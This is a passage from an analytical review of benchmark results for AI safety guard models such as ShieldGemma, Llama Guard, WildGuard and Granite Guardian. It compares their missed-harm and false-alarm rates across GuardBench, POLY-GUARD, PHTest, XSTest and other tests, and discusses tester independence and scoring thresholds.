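The broadest public test is *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Bassani and Sanchez reviewed more than 100 safety datasets, kept 35, all in English, and added five of their own, for a total of 40. Four of the new datasets are translations of the English prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. The fifth, UnsafeQA, contains about 22,000 answers to harmful questions. An uncensored language model wrote the answers and was told to answer some questions safely and others unsafely.

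They left out posts from social networks, prompts with jailbreak wording, and datasets labeled by an automatic tool. They reduced every dataset's labels to safe or unsafe because the original harm categories did not match. They scored the models with F1, or with recall on datasets that had only harmful items, including 19 of the 28 English prompt sets. They rejected AU-PRC, the measure behind Google's headline claim for ShieldGemma, because they found that it overweighted precision and hid low recall.

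The 2024 paper covers 13 models, including the first two Llama Guards but not ShieldGemma. The first Llama Guard caught 48% of HarmBench's requests, 32% of DoNotAnswer's questions, and only 13% of 977 requests related to cyberattacks. Llama Guard 2 caught 81%, 44% and 87% respectively. A general-purpose Mistral chatbot not trained as a guard often beat the first Llama Guard. A version of the first Llama Guard that NVIDIA retrained under a stricter policy caught 81% of the cyberattack requests, so the original missed so many because of its training and policy, not its size.

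GuardBench's public leaderboard, which opened in 2025, added ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and IBM's Granite Guardian models, but it does not list WildGuard. The table gives F1 on the leaderboard's two English collections, one of about 30,000 prompts and one of about 33,000 chatbot answers. The last row gives the calculated F1 for a program that flags everything.

| Model | English prompts | English responses |
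|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| MD-Judge | 86.1 | 85.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 82.8 | 77.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 82.5 | 77.4 |
| Llama Guard (first version) | 81.6 | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 77.4 | 61.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 77.2 | 64.9 |
| Flag everything | about 76 | about 68 |

If a share p of the items is harmful, a program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, which gives

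F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

About 61% of GuardBench's prompts are harmful. The response collection appears to combine UnsafeQA with BeaverTails, and about 52% of those answers are harmful. With shares this high, a program that labels everything harmful scores fairly well. ShieldGemma 9B beats it by less than two points on prompts and trails it by about seven on responses.

False alarms can lower F1 as much as missed harmful text can, but ShieldGemma 9B's F1 of 61.3 on responses still limits what its recall could have been. Recall was 44% if every flag was correct, and 75% if its flags were no more accurate than random ones, with a precision of 52%. ShieldGemma 9B therefore missed between a quarter and just over half of the harmful answers, unless it did worse than chance. The same calculation allows a recall anywhere from 63% to 100% for ShieldGemma on prompts and for Llama Guard 3 on responses. The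 leaderboard is good evidence that ShieldGemma misses harmful answers, but its F1 scores cannot show that Llama Guard 3 misses much.

Some models also had an advantage from their training data. MD-Judge, for example, was trained on the BeaverTails training set, and the BeaverTails test set makes up about a third of the response collection.

### A test of 14 models on 79,331 items

Harsh and colleagues report lower recall for Llama Guard than any other large recent test. They combined four public datasets and kept only items that fit one of eight kinds of harm, such as violence, threats and self-harm. They defined these within a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ran 14 open guard models on the resulting 79,331 items. Their ShieldGemma results cover only the 2B model, the smallest of the three, and their Llama Guard results are for Llama Guard 4.

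The table shows seven of the 14 models, with scores in per cent. The last column gives the share of safe items that each model flagged, calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Safe items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84.0 | 68.8 | 75.6 | 46 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 77.3 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 31 |
| WildGuard | 73.8 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 33 |
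| Granite Guardian 8B | 68.8 | 76.8 | 72.6 | 25 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5 | 82.2 | 58.6 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3 | 78.5 | 46.8 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 24.9 | 80.7 | 38.0 | 7 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 54.7 | 70.7 | 100 |

On these numbers, ShieldGemma 2B misses more than half of the harmful items and Llama Guard 4 misses two-thirds. Qwen3Guard ranks first only if its middle label, "controversial", is counted as harmful. Harsh and colleagues also found no meaningful link between a model's size and its recall, and described models with high precision and low recall as dangerous.

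The ranking looks less impressive when compared with the last row, which shows a program that flags everything. Because 54.7% of the items are harmful, that program has an F1 of 0.71, which is well above ShieldGemma's 0.59, close to WildGuard's 0.73, and higher than the scores of eight of the 14 models. The paper ranks models by recall, so the program would rank first.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so the program that flags everything scores only 50%. WildGuard scores 70%, ShieldGemma 2B 67% and Llama Guard 4 61%. Harsh and colleagues report the same numbers as ROC-AUC, which equals balanced accuracy when a model returns only yes or no. WildGuard leads ShieldGemma by 28 points on recall but by less than four on balanced accuracy, because it also flagged nearly three times as many safe items.

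A chart in the paper shows ShieldGemma raising false alarms on 11.7% of all items, but the tables imply 5.4%. The tables agree with one another, so their numbers are probably correct.

### How reliable the labels are

Every safe item in this test comes from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, which also supplies 73% of the harmful ones. The dataset contains snippets of web text, each split into an opening and a continuation. Google's Perspective API, an automatic classifier, had scored both halves for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues averaged the two halves' scores for each of seven kinds of toxicity and labelled the snippet harmful if the highest average exceeded 0.5. The test therefore largely measures agreement with an older classifier, and Bassani and Sanchez had excluded the dataset for that reason.

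The labels may also be based partly on text that the guard models were not given. Harsh and colleagues state that they evaluated prompts and not responses. If the models were given only the opening of each snippet, half of the score behind each label came from the rest of the snippet. BeaverTails, the second-largest source, has a similar problem because its annotators judged questions together with their answers.

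To check their choice of 0.5, Harsh and colleagues relabelled the snippets at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. The leading models' ranking by recall stayed the same, but their ranking by F1 changed. At 0.7, where only the more clearly toxic snippets count as harmful, ShieldGemma 2B has the third-highest F1 of the 14 models, at 0.545, compared with 0.531 for WildGuard and 0.494 for Qwen3Guard. Harsh and colleagues justify 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, but WildGuard's F1 is higher at 0.4. A reader who thinks Perspective's borderline cases are mostly harmless would rank ShieldGemma among the better models in this test.

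This view has stronger support in the other three sources, where the items are harmful by design or according to human annotators. The table gives recall in per cent.

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 31,583 | 11,553 | 103 | 154 |
| WildGuard | 66.6 | 93.1 | 100 | 100 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 37.9 | 65.3 | 81.6 | 89.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 22.0 | 63.1 | 92.2 | 92.9 |

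Across these three sources, WildGuard catches 93% of the harmful items, ShieldGemma 2B 66% and Llama Guard 4 64%. The two weaker models still trail WildGuard, but they miss about a third of the harmful items, compared with 55% and 67% in the headline figures. These sources contain no safe items, so they can't be used to measure how many false alarms would come with WildGuard's extra catches.

### Low recall in specialised fields

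*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models on a wider range of harms. The researchers collected more than 150 published policies from eight fields, including company codes of conduct, bar association rules and the EU AI Act, and extracted over 1,000 rules from them. Language models with few safeguards wrote examples that broke each rule. Each example has a safe counterpart on the same topic, so a model that reacts only to alarming subjects would do badly. The table gives recall in per cent for six of the fields, with the messaging part representing social media.

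| Model | Social media | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 12.6 | 22.7 | 51.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49.4 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 69.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 75.9 |
| WildGuard | 85.1 | 77.1 | 63.8 | 65.2 | 50.3 | 86.2 |

ShieldGemma's four standard rules explain its near-zero recall in finance and law. They do not mention insider trading or forged evidence, so a model that applies them correctly should let such text through. The rules are a weaker explanation for social media, where ShieldGemma 9B caught only 30% of harmful text. Hate speech and harassment are central concerns there, and two of the four rules address them.

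Kang and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to err towards missing harmful text. Llama Guard 2 is an exception, but its results show why recall alone is not enough to judge a model. Its recall on law was 87%, far above that of its successors and of WildGuard, but its F1 of 62 implies that only about half of its flags were right. Because the data has one safe counterpart for each harmful example, flagging at random would be right about as often.

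### A test in which ShieldGemma raises false alarms

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds the opposite fault in ShieldGemma. It tested 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them harmful. The harmful prompts, many with jailbreak wording, came from the S-Eval dataset, and the safe ones came from real chatbot conversations. Three large language models labelled the prompts by majority vote, and people checked a label when no model in the majority could accurately quote text to support it.

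On these prompts, F1 was 60.5 for ShieldGemma 9B, 66.5 for Llama Guard 4, 73.1 for Llama Guard 3 and 86.4 for WildGuard. Flagging every prompt would score about 73. Wu and colleagues found that all the ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged a larger share of safe text than the share of harmful text they missed, so ShieldGemma's low score is weaker evidence that it misses too much. Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard mostly erred by missing harmful text.

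It is hard to believe that the ShieldGemma result describes the model accurately. Of the prompts, 57% were harmful, and ShieldGemma 9B had an F1 of 60.5 with more false alarms than misses, so it must have flagged over 40% of the safe prompts. Its balanced accuracy would then be at most about 57%, close to guessing. No other test discussed here produced a result like that for the 9B model, and even the 2B model flagged only 12% of the safe snippets in the test by Harsh and colleagues. The most likely cause is an unsuitable prompt or a mistake in reading the model's output. The finding that Llama Guard 3 and 4 mostly miss is easier to accept because it agrees with the results of Kang and colleagues.

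### Comparisons by rival developers

ShieldGemma also does badly in papers that introduce competing models. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model from the company Fastino Labs with only 0.3 billion parameters. The paper's table gives ShieldGemma 27B an average F1 of 69.6 on five prompt sets and 66.5 on four response sets, compared with 88.0 and 82.4 for WildGuard and 82.5 and 70.8 for Llama Guard 4. The paper uses ShieldGemma 27B's low scores to argue that size matters less than training data and method.

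These rows add no new evidence about ShieldGemma. All nine of its scores match those in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* to the decimal place, as do Llama Guard 4's and WildGuard's. One of the nine is the optimal F1 of 80.5 that Google reported on OpenAI's set.

Alibaba's researchers do seem to have rerun ShieldGemma for *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper about another of the company's guard models. They gave ShieldGemma the rules from Google's paper. ShieldGemma 9B averaged 67.9 on ten prompt sets and 57.5 on seven response sets. Llama Guard 3 averaged 73.6 on the prompt sets and 72.8 on the response sets, Llama Guard 4 averaged 68.1 and 67.9, and WildGuard averaged 76.6 on both.

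One of the test sets, S-Eval, favours Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard because it also supplied that model's list of harms and much of its training data. On S-Eval's responses, the larger YuFeng-XGuard scores 91.1, WildGuard 43.1 and ShieldGemma 22.6. Leaving S-Eval out raises ShieldGemma's response average to 63.4 and WildGuard's to 82.2, but barely changes the gap between them. On prompts, leaving it out moves ShieldGemma 9B just ahead of Llama Guard 4, by 69.1 to 68.9. The bias does not explain ShieldGemma's low ranking.

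This run's SimpleSafetyTests score implies that the model flagged about 92 of the 100 prompts, 20 more than the score in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* implies, although both scores were published by groups at the same company. Because the model's results depend so much on its set-up, a single laboratory's recall figure is weak evidence of how often the model misses harmful text elsewhere.

### Who counts as independent

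A tester who sells a guard model has a reason to choose datasets on which competitors do badly, so the next table groups the studies by who ran them. Scores are average F1 on prompts, except in the row for Kang and colleagues, which shows average recall over 12 fields and subfields.

| Who ran the test | Study | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
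| Public body | GuardBench leaderboard | 77.4 (9B) | 82.5 | – | – |
| University and an oil company | Wu and colleagues | 60.5 (9B) | 73.1 | 66.5 | 86.4 |
| Universities and an AI security company | Kang and colleagues | 19.7 (9B) | 37.1 | 40.5 | 75.5 |
| AI company with no model in the test | Harsh and colleagues | 58.6 (2B) | – | 46.8 | 73.4 |
| Rival developer | *YuFeng-XGuard* | 67.9 (9B) | 73.6 | 68.1 | 76.6 |
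| Rival developer, partly copied scores | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | 70.4 (9B) | 79.4 | 75.9 | 85.8 |

The three families rank in nearly the same order regardless of who tested them. WildGuard leads in every row where it appears, and Llama Guard 3 beats ShieldGemma 9B in every row that has both. Only the order of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 varies, and it does not follow the testers' interests, so rivals' self-interest cannot explain ShieldGemma's poor results. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a gift from Google, but this does not seem to have helped ShieldGemma.

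Self-interest matters more at the top of each ranking, where the Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard papers both put their own model. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's models took six of the top ten places on an outside leaderboard, GuardBench, which it calls the first independent measure of guard models. The Joint Research Centre, which developed GuardBench, sells no guard model, so "independent" is a fair description of how the datasets were chosen. Kang and colleagues also found that a 3B Granite Guardian had higher recall than WildGuard in most of their fields, which gives IBM's result some support.

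However, the leaderboard's independence is limited. Bassani invites outsiders to submit results and provides scripts for reproducing them, but the leaderboard does not list who ran each model. It also has no entries for WildGuard or Qwen3Guard, two of Granite Guardian's strongest competitors.

Artificial Analysis is harder to classify. Its partner NVIDIA has several models in the comparison, but the firm says it did the analysis independently. It also publishes every prompt it used, so others can check the set-up. NVIDIA's models ran with their built-in templates or with prompts NVIDIA had written for them. ShieldGemma 9B ran with one broad rule that Artificial Analysis wrote in place of Google's separate rules. That rule covers weapons, fraud, self-harm, hate, harassment and more, but does not mention sexually explicit content, which one of Google's rules covers. The broad rule would have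 put ShieldGemma at a disadvantage even if the tester had no commercial ties.

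## The view that false alarms matter as much as misses

Most messages to a chatbot are harmless. If 2% of them are harmful, a guard model that catches every harmful message but also flags 5% of the rest will produce more than twice as many wrong flags as right ones. Each wrong flag blocks someone with an ordinary question. On this view, a guard that rarely flags harmless text can be the better choice even if it misses more harmful messages, and test sets made up mostly of harmful prompts don't show this advantage.

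### How the share of harmful prompts changes the ranking

In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, Model A had a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless prompts flagged) of 1.1%. Model B had 85% and 7.2%. B had the higher F1, but that result depended on the mix of 100 harmful and 900 harmless prompts. For recall r, false-alarm rate f and a share p of harmful prompts,

F1 = 2rp / (rp + f(1 − p) + p)

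If only 20 of the 1,000 prompts are harmful and each model keeps its recall and false-alarm rate, A catches 10 of them and flags about 11 harmless prompts, while B catches 17 and flags about 71. A now has the higher F1, at 0.49 compared with 0.32 for B. If 500 prompts are harmful, B has the higher F1, at 0.88 compared with 0.66 for A.

| Share harmful | F1, Model A | F1, Model B | B's extra false alarms per extra harmful prompt caught |
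|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.49 | 0.32 | 8.6 |
| 7% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.2 |

The two models perform equally well when about 7% of prompts are harmful, which is the share of toxic prompts Artificial Analysis reports for the longer version of ToxicChat. ToxicChat's prompts come from real users, so it is closer to live traffic than the other common test sets. In most of those, between 31% and 65% of the items are harmful, which favours models like B.

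The same reversal can happen with real models. WildGuard's F1 was well above ShieldGemma 2B's in the test by Harsh and colleagues, where more than half of the items were harmful. If each model's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, ShieldGemma 2B would have the higher F1 in any traffic where less than about 18% of items were harmful.

However, F1 alone isn't enough to decide which model a company should use. When 2% of prompts are harmful, B, the more aggressive model, raises 8.6 extra false alarms for each extra harmful prompt it catches. A company that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should still choose B, and one that considers it five times as bad should choose A. The ratio rises as harmful prompts become rarer. At 0.1% harmful, it is about 174, so a company should choose B only if it considers a miss more than about 174 times as bad as a false alarm.

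### Test sets of harmless text that looks harmful

Guard models rarely flag plainly harmless prompts, such as a request for a soup recipe. Testers therefore look for false alarms efficiently by collecting harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

XSTest has 250 safe prompts that use words common in unsafe requests, such as "kill". It also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) treats the false-alarm rate as the most relevant result on XSTest. Arbiter, the guard model the paper introduces, wrongly flagged 12 of the 250 safe prompts (4.8%).

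Many papers report only F1 on XSTest, which combines false alarms and misses into one score. The score still puts an upper limit on false alarms, because for a given F1 their number is highest when the model catches all 200 unsafe prompts. Lek and colleagues measured an F1 of 94.6 for WildGuard, the best of the 13 models they tested, so it flagged at most 23 of the safe prompts, or 9%.

OR-Bench is a larger benchmark for needless refusals, with a subset of especially difficult prompts. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, placed guard models in front of a chatbot and sent 100 prompts of each kind. From the differences they report between harmful and harmless prompts, one can work out how many each guard blocked:

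| Prompts | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 81 |
| Harmless, difficult | 78 | 10 |
| Harmless, ordinary | 13 | 1 |

WildGuard caught every harmful prompt, but it also blocked more than three-quarters of the difficult harmless ones. On ordinary harmless prompts, its false-alarm rate was 13%, compared with 1% for Llama Guard 3. At those rates, if 2% of traffic were harmful, WildGuard's F1 would be 0.24 and Llama Guard 3's would be 0.70. If 50% were harmful, WildGuard would lead by 0.94 to 0.89. The samples are small, so Llama Guard 3's true false-alarm rate could be several times higher, but even at 5% it would still beat WildGuard when 2% of traffic is harmful. WildGuard's 13% may overstate its false-alarm rate in everyday use, since even the ordinary prompts come from a benchmark about over-refusal.

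### PHTest

PHTest consists of automatically generated prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Lek and colleagues used only the prompts that annotators had marked as harmless, leaving out the controversial ones, so accuracy on this set is the share of these prompts that a model lets through. The table shows this accuracy alongside F1 on XSTest and average F1 over the six datasets that mix harmful and harmless items. Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard.

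| Model | PHTest accuracy | XSTest F1 | Average F1, six mixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 98.0 | 41.2 | 35.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 97.5 | 70.8 | 35.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94.8 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 93.2 | 83.4 | 75.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 89.8 | 82.0 | 74.6 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 87.9 | 88.8 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 80.2 | 90.8 | 82.8 |
| WildGuard | 77.0 | 94.6 | 84.8 |
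| Granite Guardian 5B | 73.3 | 85.5 | 82.3 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.9 | 79.9 | 70.1 |

A guard model that never flagged anything would score 100 on PHTest, and the two top-scoring models, ShieldGemma 2B and 27B, rarely flag anything. On BeaverTails, where 57% of the answers are harmful, the 2B model had an F1 of 25.2. That means it caught 14% of the harmful answers if all its flags were correct, or 16% if its flags were no better than random. The same calculation gives 17% to 19% for the 27B model. Their PHTest scores are therefore not evidence that they can tell a question about killing a mosquito from one about killing a person. The 27B model's results also come from the rerun that probably had a fault.

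The Llama Guard results are more impressive because both models let through more than 93% of the harmless prompts while keeping an average F1 above 75. Llama Guard 3 beats ShieldGemma 9B on all three measures, so on this evidence a company worried about false alarms would have little reason to prefer ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 3's average F1 is about seven points lower than WildGuard's, but it blocks only 5% of PHTest's prompts, compared with 23% for WildGuard.

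Qwen3Guard's score depends partly on the testers' decision to run it in strict mode, which counts "controversial" items as harmful. They chose that mode because it performed best. A looser setting would probably have let more PHTest prompts through and caught less harmful text elsewhere.

Lek and colleagues say WildGuard raises false alarms because a model trained to output a single verdict word learns a shortcut, reacting to alarming phrases without considering the rest of the text. They trained LLaDA-Guard to judge whether a "safe" or an "unsafe" label better explains the whole message. But Llama Guard also outputs a verdict word, and both of its recent versions let through more of PHTest than LLaDA-Guard does, so the training method can't be the whole explanation. The choice of training examples and safety policy probably matters too.

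### The hard safe examples in POLY-GUARD

PHTest has no harmful prompts, so it cannot measure recall. POLY-GUARD can measure both misses and false alarms because it pairs each harmful example with a safe one. Kang and colleagues made the safe versions by giving a language model the harmful text and telling it to make the purpose protective, educational or satirical with as few changes as possible. The model had to keep the sensitive subject and could not add a disclaimer.

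The table shows results, in per cent, for online communities such as Reddit and Discord. The false-alarm rate is the average of the rates on those two platforms.

| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88 | 47 | 71 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 87 | 57 | 65 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60 | 19 | 71 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 52 | 7 | 73 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45 | 45 | 50 |
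| ShieldGemma 9B | 29 | 5 | 62 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 3 | 0.2 | 51 |

WildGuard's F1 here is 74.3 and Llama Guard 3 8B's is 63.3, but Llama Guard 3 has slightly higher balanced accuracy. WildGuard's advantage in F1 comes from the even split between harmful and safe examples. With these recall and false-alarm rates, Llama Guard 3 would have the higher F1 if less than about a third of the examples were harmful.

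The two smallest models fail in different ways. ShieldGemma 2B flags almost nothing. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 flags 45% of harmful examples and 45% of safe ones, so its verdicts don't help distinguish between them.

On social media, the 19 guard models that Kang and colleagues tested had an average precision of 0.70 and an average recall of 0.48. They conclude from this gap that guard models err towards misses. But the data was split evenly between harmful and safe examples, so these averages mean that the typical model also flagged about a fifth of the safe ones. At that rate, if 2% of traffic were harmful, fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct. The true figure should be better, because everyday messages are much easier to classify than these examples.

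Some of the posts counted as false alarms may also have been flagged correctly. The "safe" label is right only if the rewriting model removed the harmful purpose, but its instructions were to keep the original concept and make only minimal edits, so a rewritten post could still break a platform's rules.

### Where the over-blocking tests disagree

WildGuard leads on XSTest but does badly on PHTest, although both contain harmless prompts with alarming words. The next table shows the percentage of harmless items flagged in each test. The XSTest figures are the highest rates consistent with the F1 scores, and the POLY-GUARD ranges cover Reddit, Discord, YouTube and Spotify.

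| Harmless text | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe prompts | at most 9 | at most 21 | at most 35 |
| PHTest | 23 | 5 | 10 |
| OR-Bench, ordinary | 13 | 1 | – |
| OR-Bench, difficult | 78 | 10 | – |
| POLY-GUARD, social media | 41–49 | 5–9 | 2–10 |

WildGuard has a low false-alarm rate on XSTest, but it raised far more false alarms than Llama Guard 3 on PHTest, OR-Bench and POLY-GUARD, which use other wording. Its developers modelled part of its training data on XSTest's categories, so it had probably learned to ignore the kind of alarming wording XSTest uses. XSTest is therefore a poor guide to how often WildGuard will block harmless text.

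WildGuard does not flag every prompt that contains a suspicious cue, however. Lek and colleagues also tested the models on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to take over a chatbot). Of 339 prompts, WildGuard flagged 5, Llama Guard 3 flagged 1, ShieldGemma flagged none and Granite Guardian flagged 20. WildGuard's false alarms rose only from one to three as trigger words accumulated, though Lek and colleagues describe this as becoming more defensive. Only Granite Guardian's rise, from 2 to 12, is large enough to be meaningful.

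ShieldGemma 9B's low false-alarm rates are another reason to doubt Wu and colleagues' finding that it mainly over-blocks, since the safe prompts they used should be easier to recognise as harmless than anything in PHTest or POLY-GUARD.

### False alarms on safe answers

Guards can also over-block when they classify responses. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe answers and paired each one with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe prompt. A guard judging only the answer should have given the same verdict both times. With the unsafe prompt, the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 13 for Llama Guard 4. ShieldGemma, which has a separate template for judging responses, showed no increase.

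When a guard blocks a chatbot's polite refusal of a harmful request, it often makes little difference to the user, who sees a blocked message instead of the refusal. But this kind of false alarm weakens Meta's case for checking answers, which was that an output guard lets through safe replies to dangerous questions. It also matters to researchers who use guard models to count a chatbot's harmful answers, because they would count some refusals as harmful.

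### Whether fewer misses must mean more false alarms

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that no guardrail can minimise missed harm, loss of useful answers and inconvenience to users all at once. They tested commercial services, open models and general chatbots on five datasets meant to reveal needless blocking and five datasets of attacks, but did not include ShieldGemma or WildGuard. The researchers work at Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they tested, and they present that product as a well-balanced option.

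Their results include the clearest case of a system scoring high by flagging almost nothing. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored 1.000 on PHTest but 0.010 on SAGE, a set of synthetic harmful requests. These scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each label, weighted by how common the label is. When every item has the same label, the share a model classifies correctly is F1 / (2 − F1), the earlier formula for recall.

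Azure therefore let through all of PHTest's prompts but caught only about 0.5% of SAGE's requests. Llama Guard scored 0.971 on PHTest, which means it let through 94% of the prompts, in line with Lek and colleagues' results. It scored 0.897 on SAGE but 0.636 on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests.

These results support a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. For a single model, lowering the cut-off to reduce misses risks more false alarms, but one model can still beat another on both. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-4o mini, scored 0.928 on PHTest and 0.978 on SAGE, while a product from the company Guardrails AI scored 0.917 and 0.600. NeMo was more accurate but slower, taking about a second per message compared with a third of a second.

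*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared a wider range of chatbot defences and also found one that became worse at blocking unsafe prompts because of the mechanism that reduced its needless refusals. Over-refusal varied with the chatbot as well as the defence, so a false-alarm rate measured in one system may not hold in another.

Some false alarms have causes other than alarming words. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 0.938 on PHTest but 0.112 on a public collection of ready-made ChatGPT prompts, which implies that it blocked about 94% of the prompts in that collection. Many of them tell the chatbot to play a role, as jailbreaks often do. A company whose customers write such prompts would learn little about this problem from PHTest.

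A guard model's false alarms also add to those of other safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counted every harmless prompt that went unanswered, whether a filter blocked it or the chatbot refused. The unprotected chatbot refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. With an 8B guard model in place, 26% of the 100 went unanswered, as did 35% of 400 OR-Bench prompts. Without the guard model, six other safeguards refused 56% of the 100 between them.

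In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, PolyGuard-8B, a multilingual guard model unrelated to the POLY-GUARD dataset, had the lowest combined error rate for prompts. It missed 9.6% of the harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of the safe ones, with an F1 of 91. If 20 of every 1,000 messages in real traffic were harmful, those rates would produce about 18 correct flags and 89 false alarms. If a company blocked every flagged message, about five out of six blocked messages would be safe.

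## Where the cut-off is set and whether the probabilities can be trusted

A guard model can miss harmful text in two ways. It may score the text lower than harmless messages, in which case no cut-off will separate them. Or it may score the text higher than harmless messages but still below the cut-off, in which case lowering the cut-off fixes the problem. Most published recall figures can't be used to tell these apart, because they come from a cut-off of 0.5 or from the single verdict word that the model outputs, which is usually equivalent.

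### How ShieldGemma's score works

The full formula for the score in *ShieldGemma* is

score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

where LL is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a word, T is the temperature and α is the smoothing term. Google's published settings, T = 1 and α = 0, reduce this to the simple ratio given earlier.

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.54, with the rest spread over other words. The score is 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10. Raising T to 2 replaces each probability with its square root, and the score becomes 0.25. Leaving T at 1 and setting α to 0.1 gives 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.20. Both settings move scores closer to 0.5, but neither can change a verdict at a cut-off of 0.5, because the score is above 0.5 only when "Yes" is more likely than "No".

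The settings do change which prompts every other cut-off flags. A cut-off of 0.10 at T = 1 flags the same prompts as one of 0.25 at T = 2, so a developer who copies someone else's cut-off also needs their temperature. Unlike temperature, smoothing can slightly change the order of the prompts, because it affects prompts more when the model gives much of its probability to other words.

### Why three measures can give three rankings

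Suppose three models score the same ten prompts, four of them harmful. If each model's prompts are ranked from highest score to lowest, its AU-PRC here is the average of the precision at each harmful prompt.

| Model | Scores of harmful prompts | Harmless prompts scoring above 0.1 | F1 at 0.5 | Optimal F1 | AU-PRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | None | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
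| D | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

Model C ranks the prompts perfectly but flags nothing at 0.5. Model E's only mistake at 0.5 is flagging one harmless prompt, but that prompt has the highest score, which lowers precision at every lower cut-off. From best to worst, the models rank E, D, C on F1 at 0.5; C, E, D on optimal F1; and C, D, E on AU-PRC.

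ShieldGemma's published results show the same effect. Lek and colleagues measured F1 at 0.5, while Google reported optimal F1.

| Model | ToxicChat, F1 at 0.5 | ToxicChat, Google's optimal F1 | OpenAI Moderation, F1 at 0.5 | OpenAI Moderation, Google's optimal F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 17.0 | 70.4 | 16.2 | 81.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.3 | 69.4 | 78.9 | 82.1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 30.2 | 72.9 | 50.9 | 80.5 |

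Lek and colleagues give two reasons for using a cut-off of 0.5 throughout. Companies often don't know what share of their traffic is harmful, which they would need to tune a cut-off well. Guard models have also been trained on mixtures of datasets in which the harmful share varies, so no other single value is an obvious choice.

For the 9B model, the cut-off hardly matters on these two datasets, since its scores at the fixed cut-off are one and three points below Google's scores at the optimal cut-off. For the other two sizes, the gaps are between 30 and 65 points. The cut-off can't explain all of this difference, because their AU-PRC in the rerun was also far below Google's.

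AU-PRC can be used to estimate the minimum F1 gain from a better cut-off. The 2B model's AU-PRC on ToxicChat was 59.7, and a precision-recall curve with that much area under it must reach an F1 of at least about 47 at some point. The same calculation gives 48 on OpenAI's set. A better cut-off would therefore have raised the 2B model's F1 by at least 30 points on each dataset. For the 27B model, the minimum gain is about 20 points on ToxicChat and three or four on OpenAI's set.

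The clearest cases are the two large sets of chatbot answers. On BeaverTails, the 2B and 9B models have the same AU-PRC, 86.8, but F1 scores of 25.2 and 68.8. On SafeRLHF, the 2B model ranks answers slightly better than the 9B (AU-PRC of 90.9 vs. 88.4) but has less than half its F1 (26.2 vs. 62.7).

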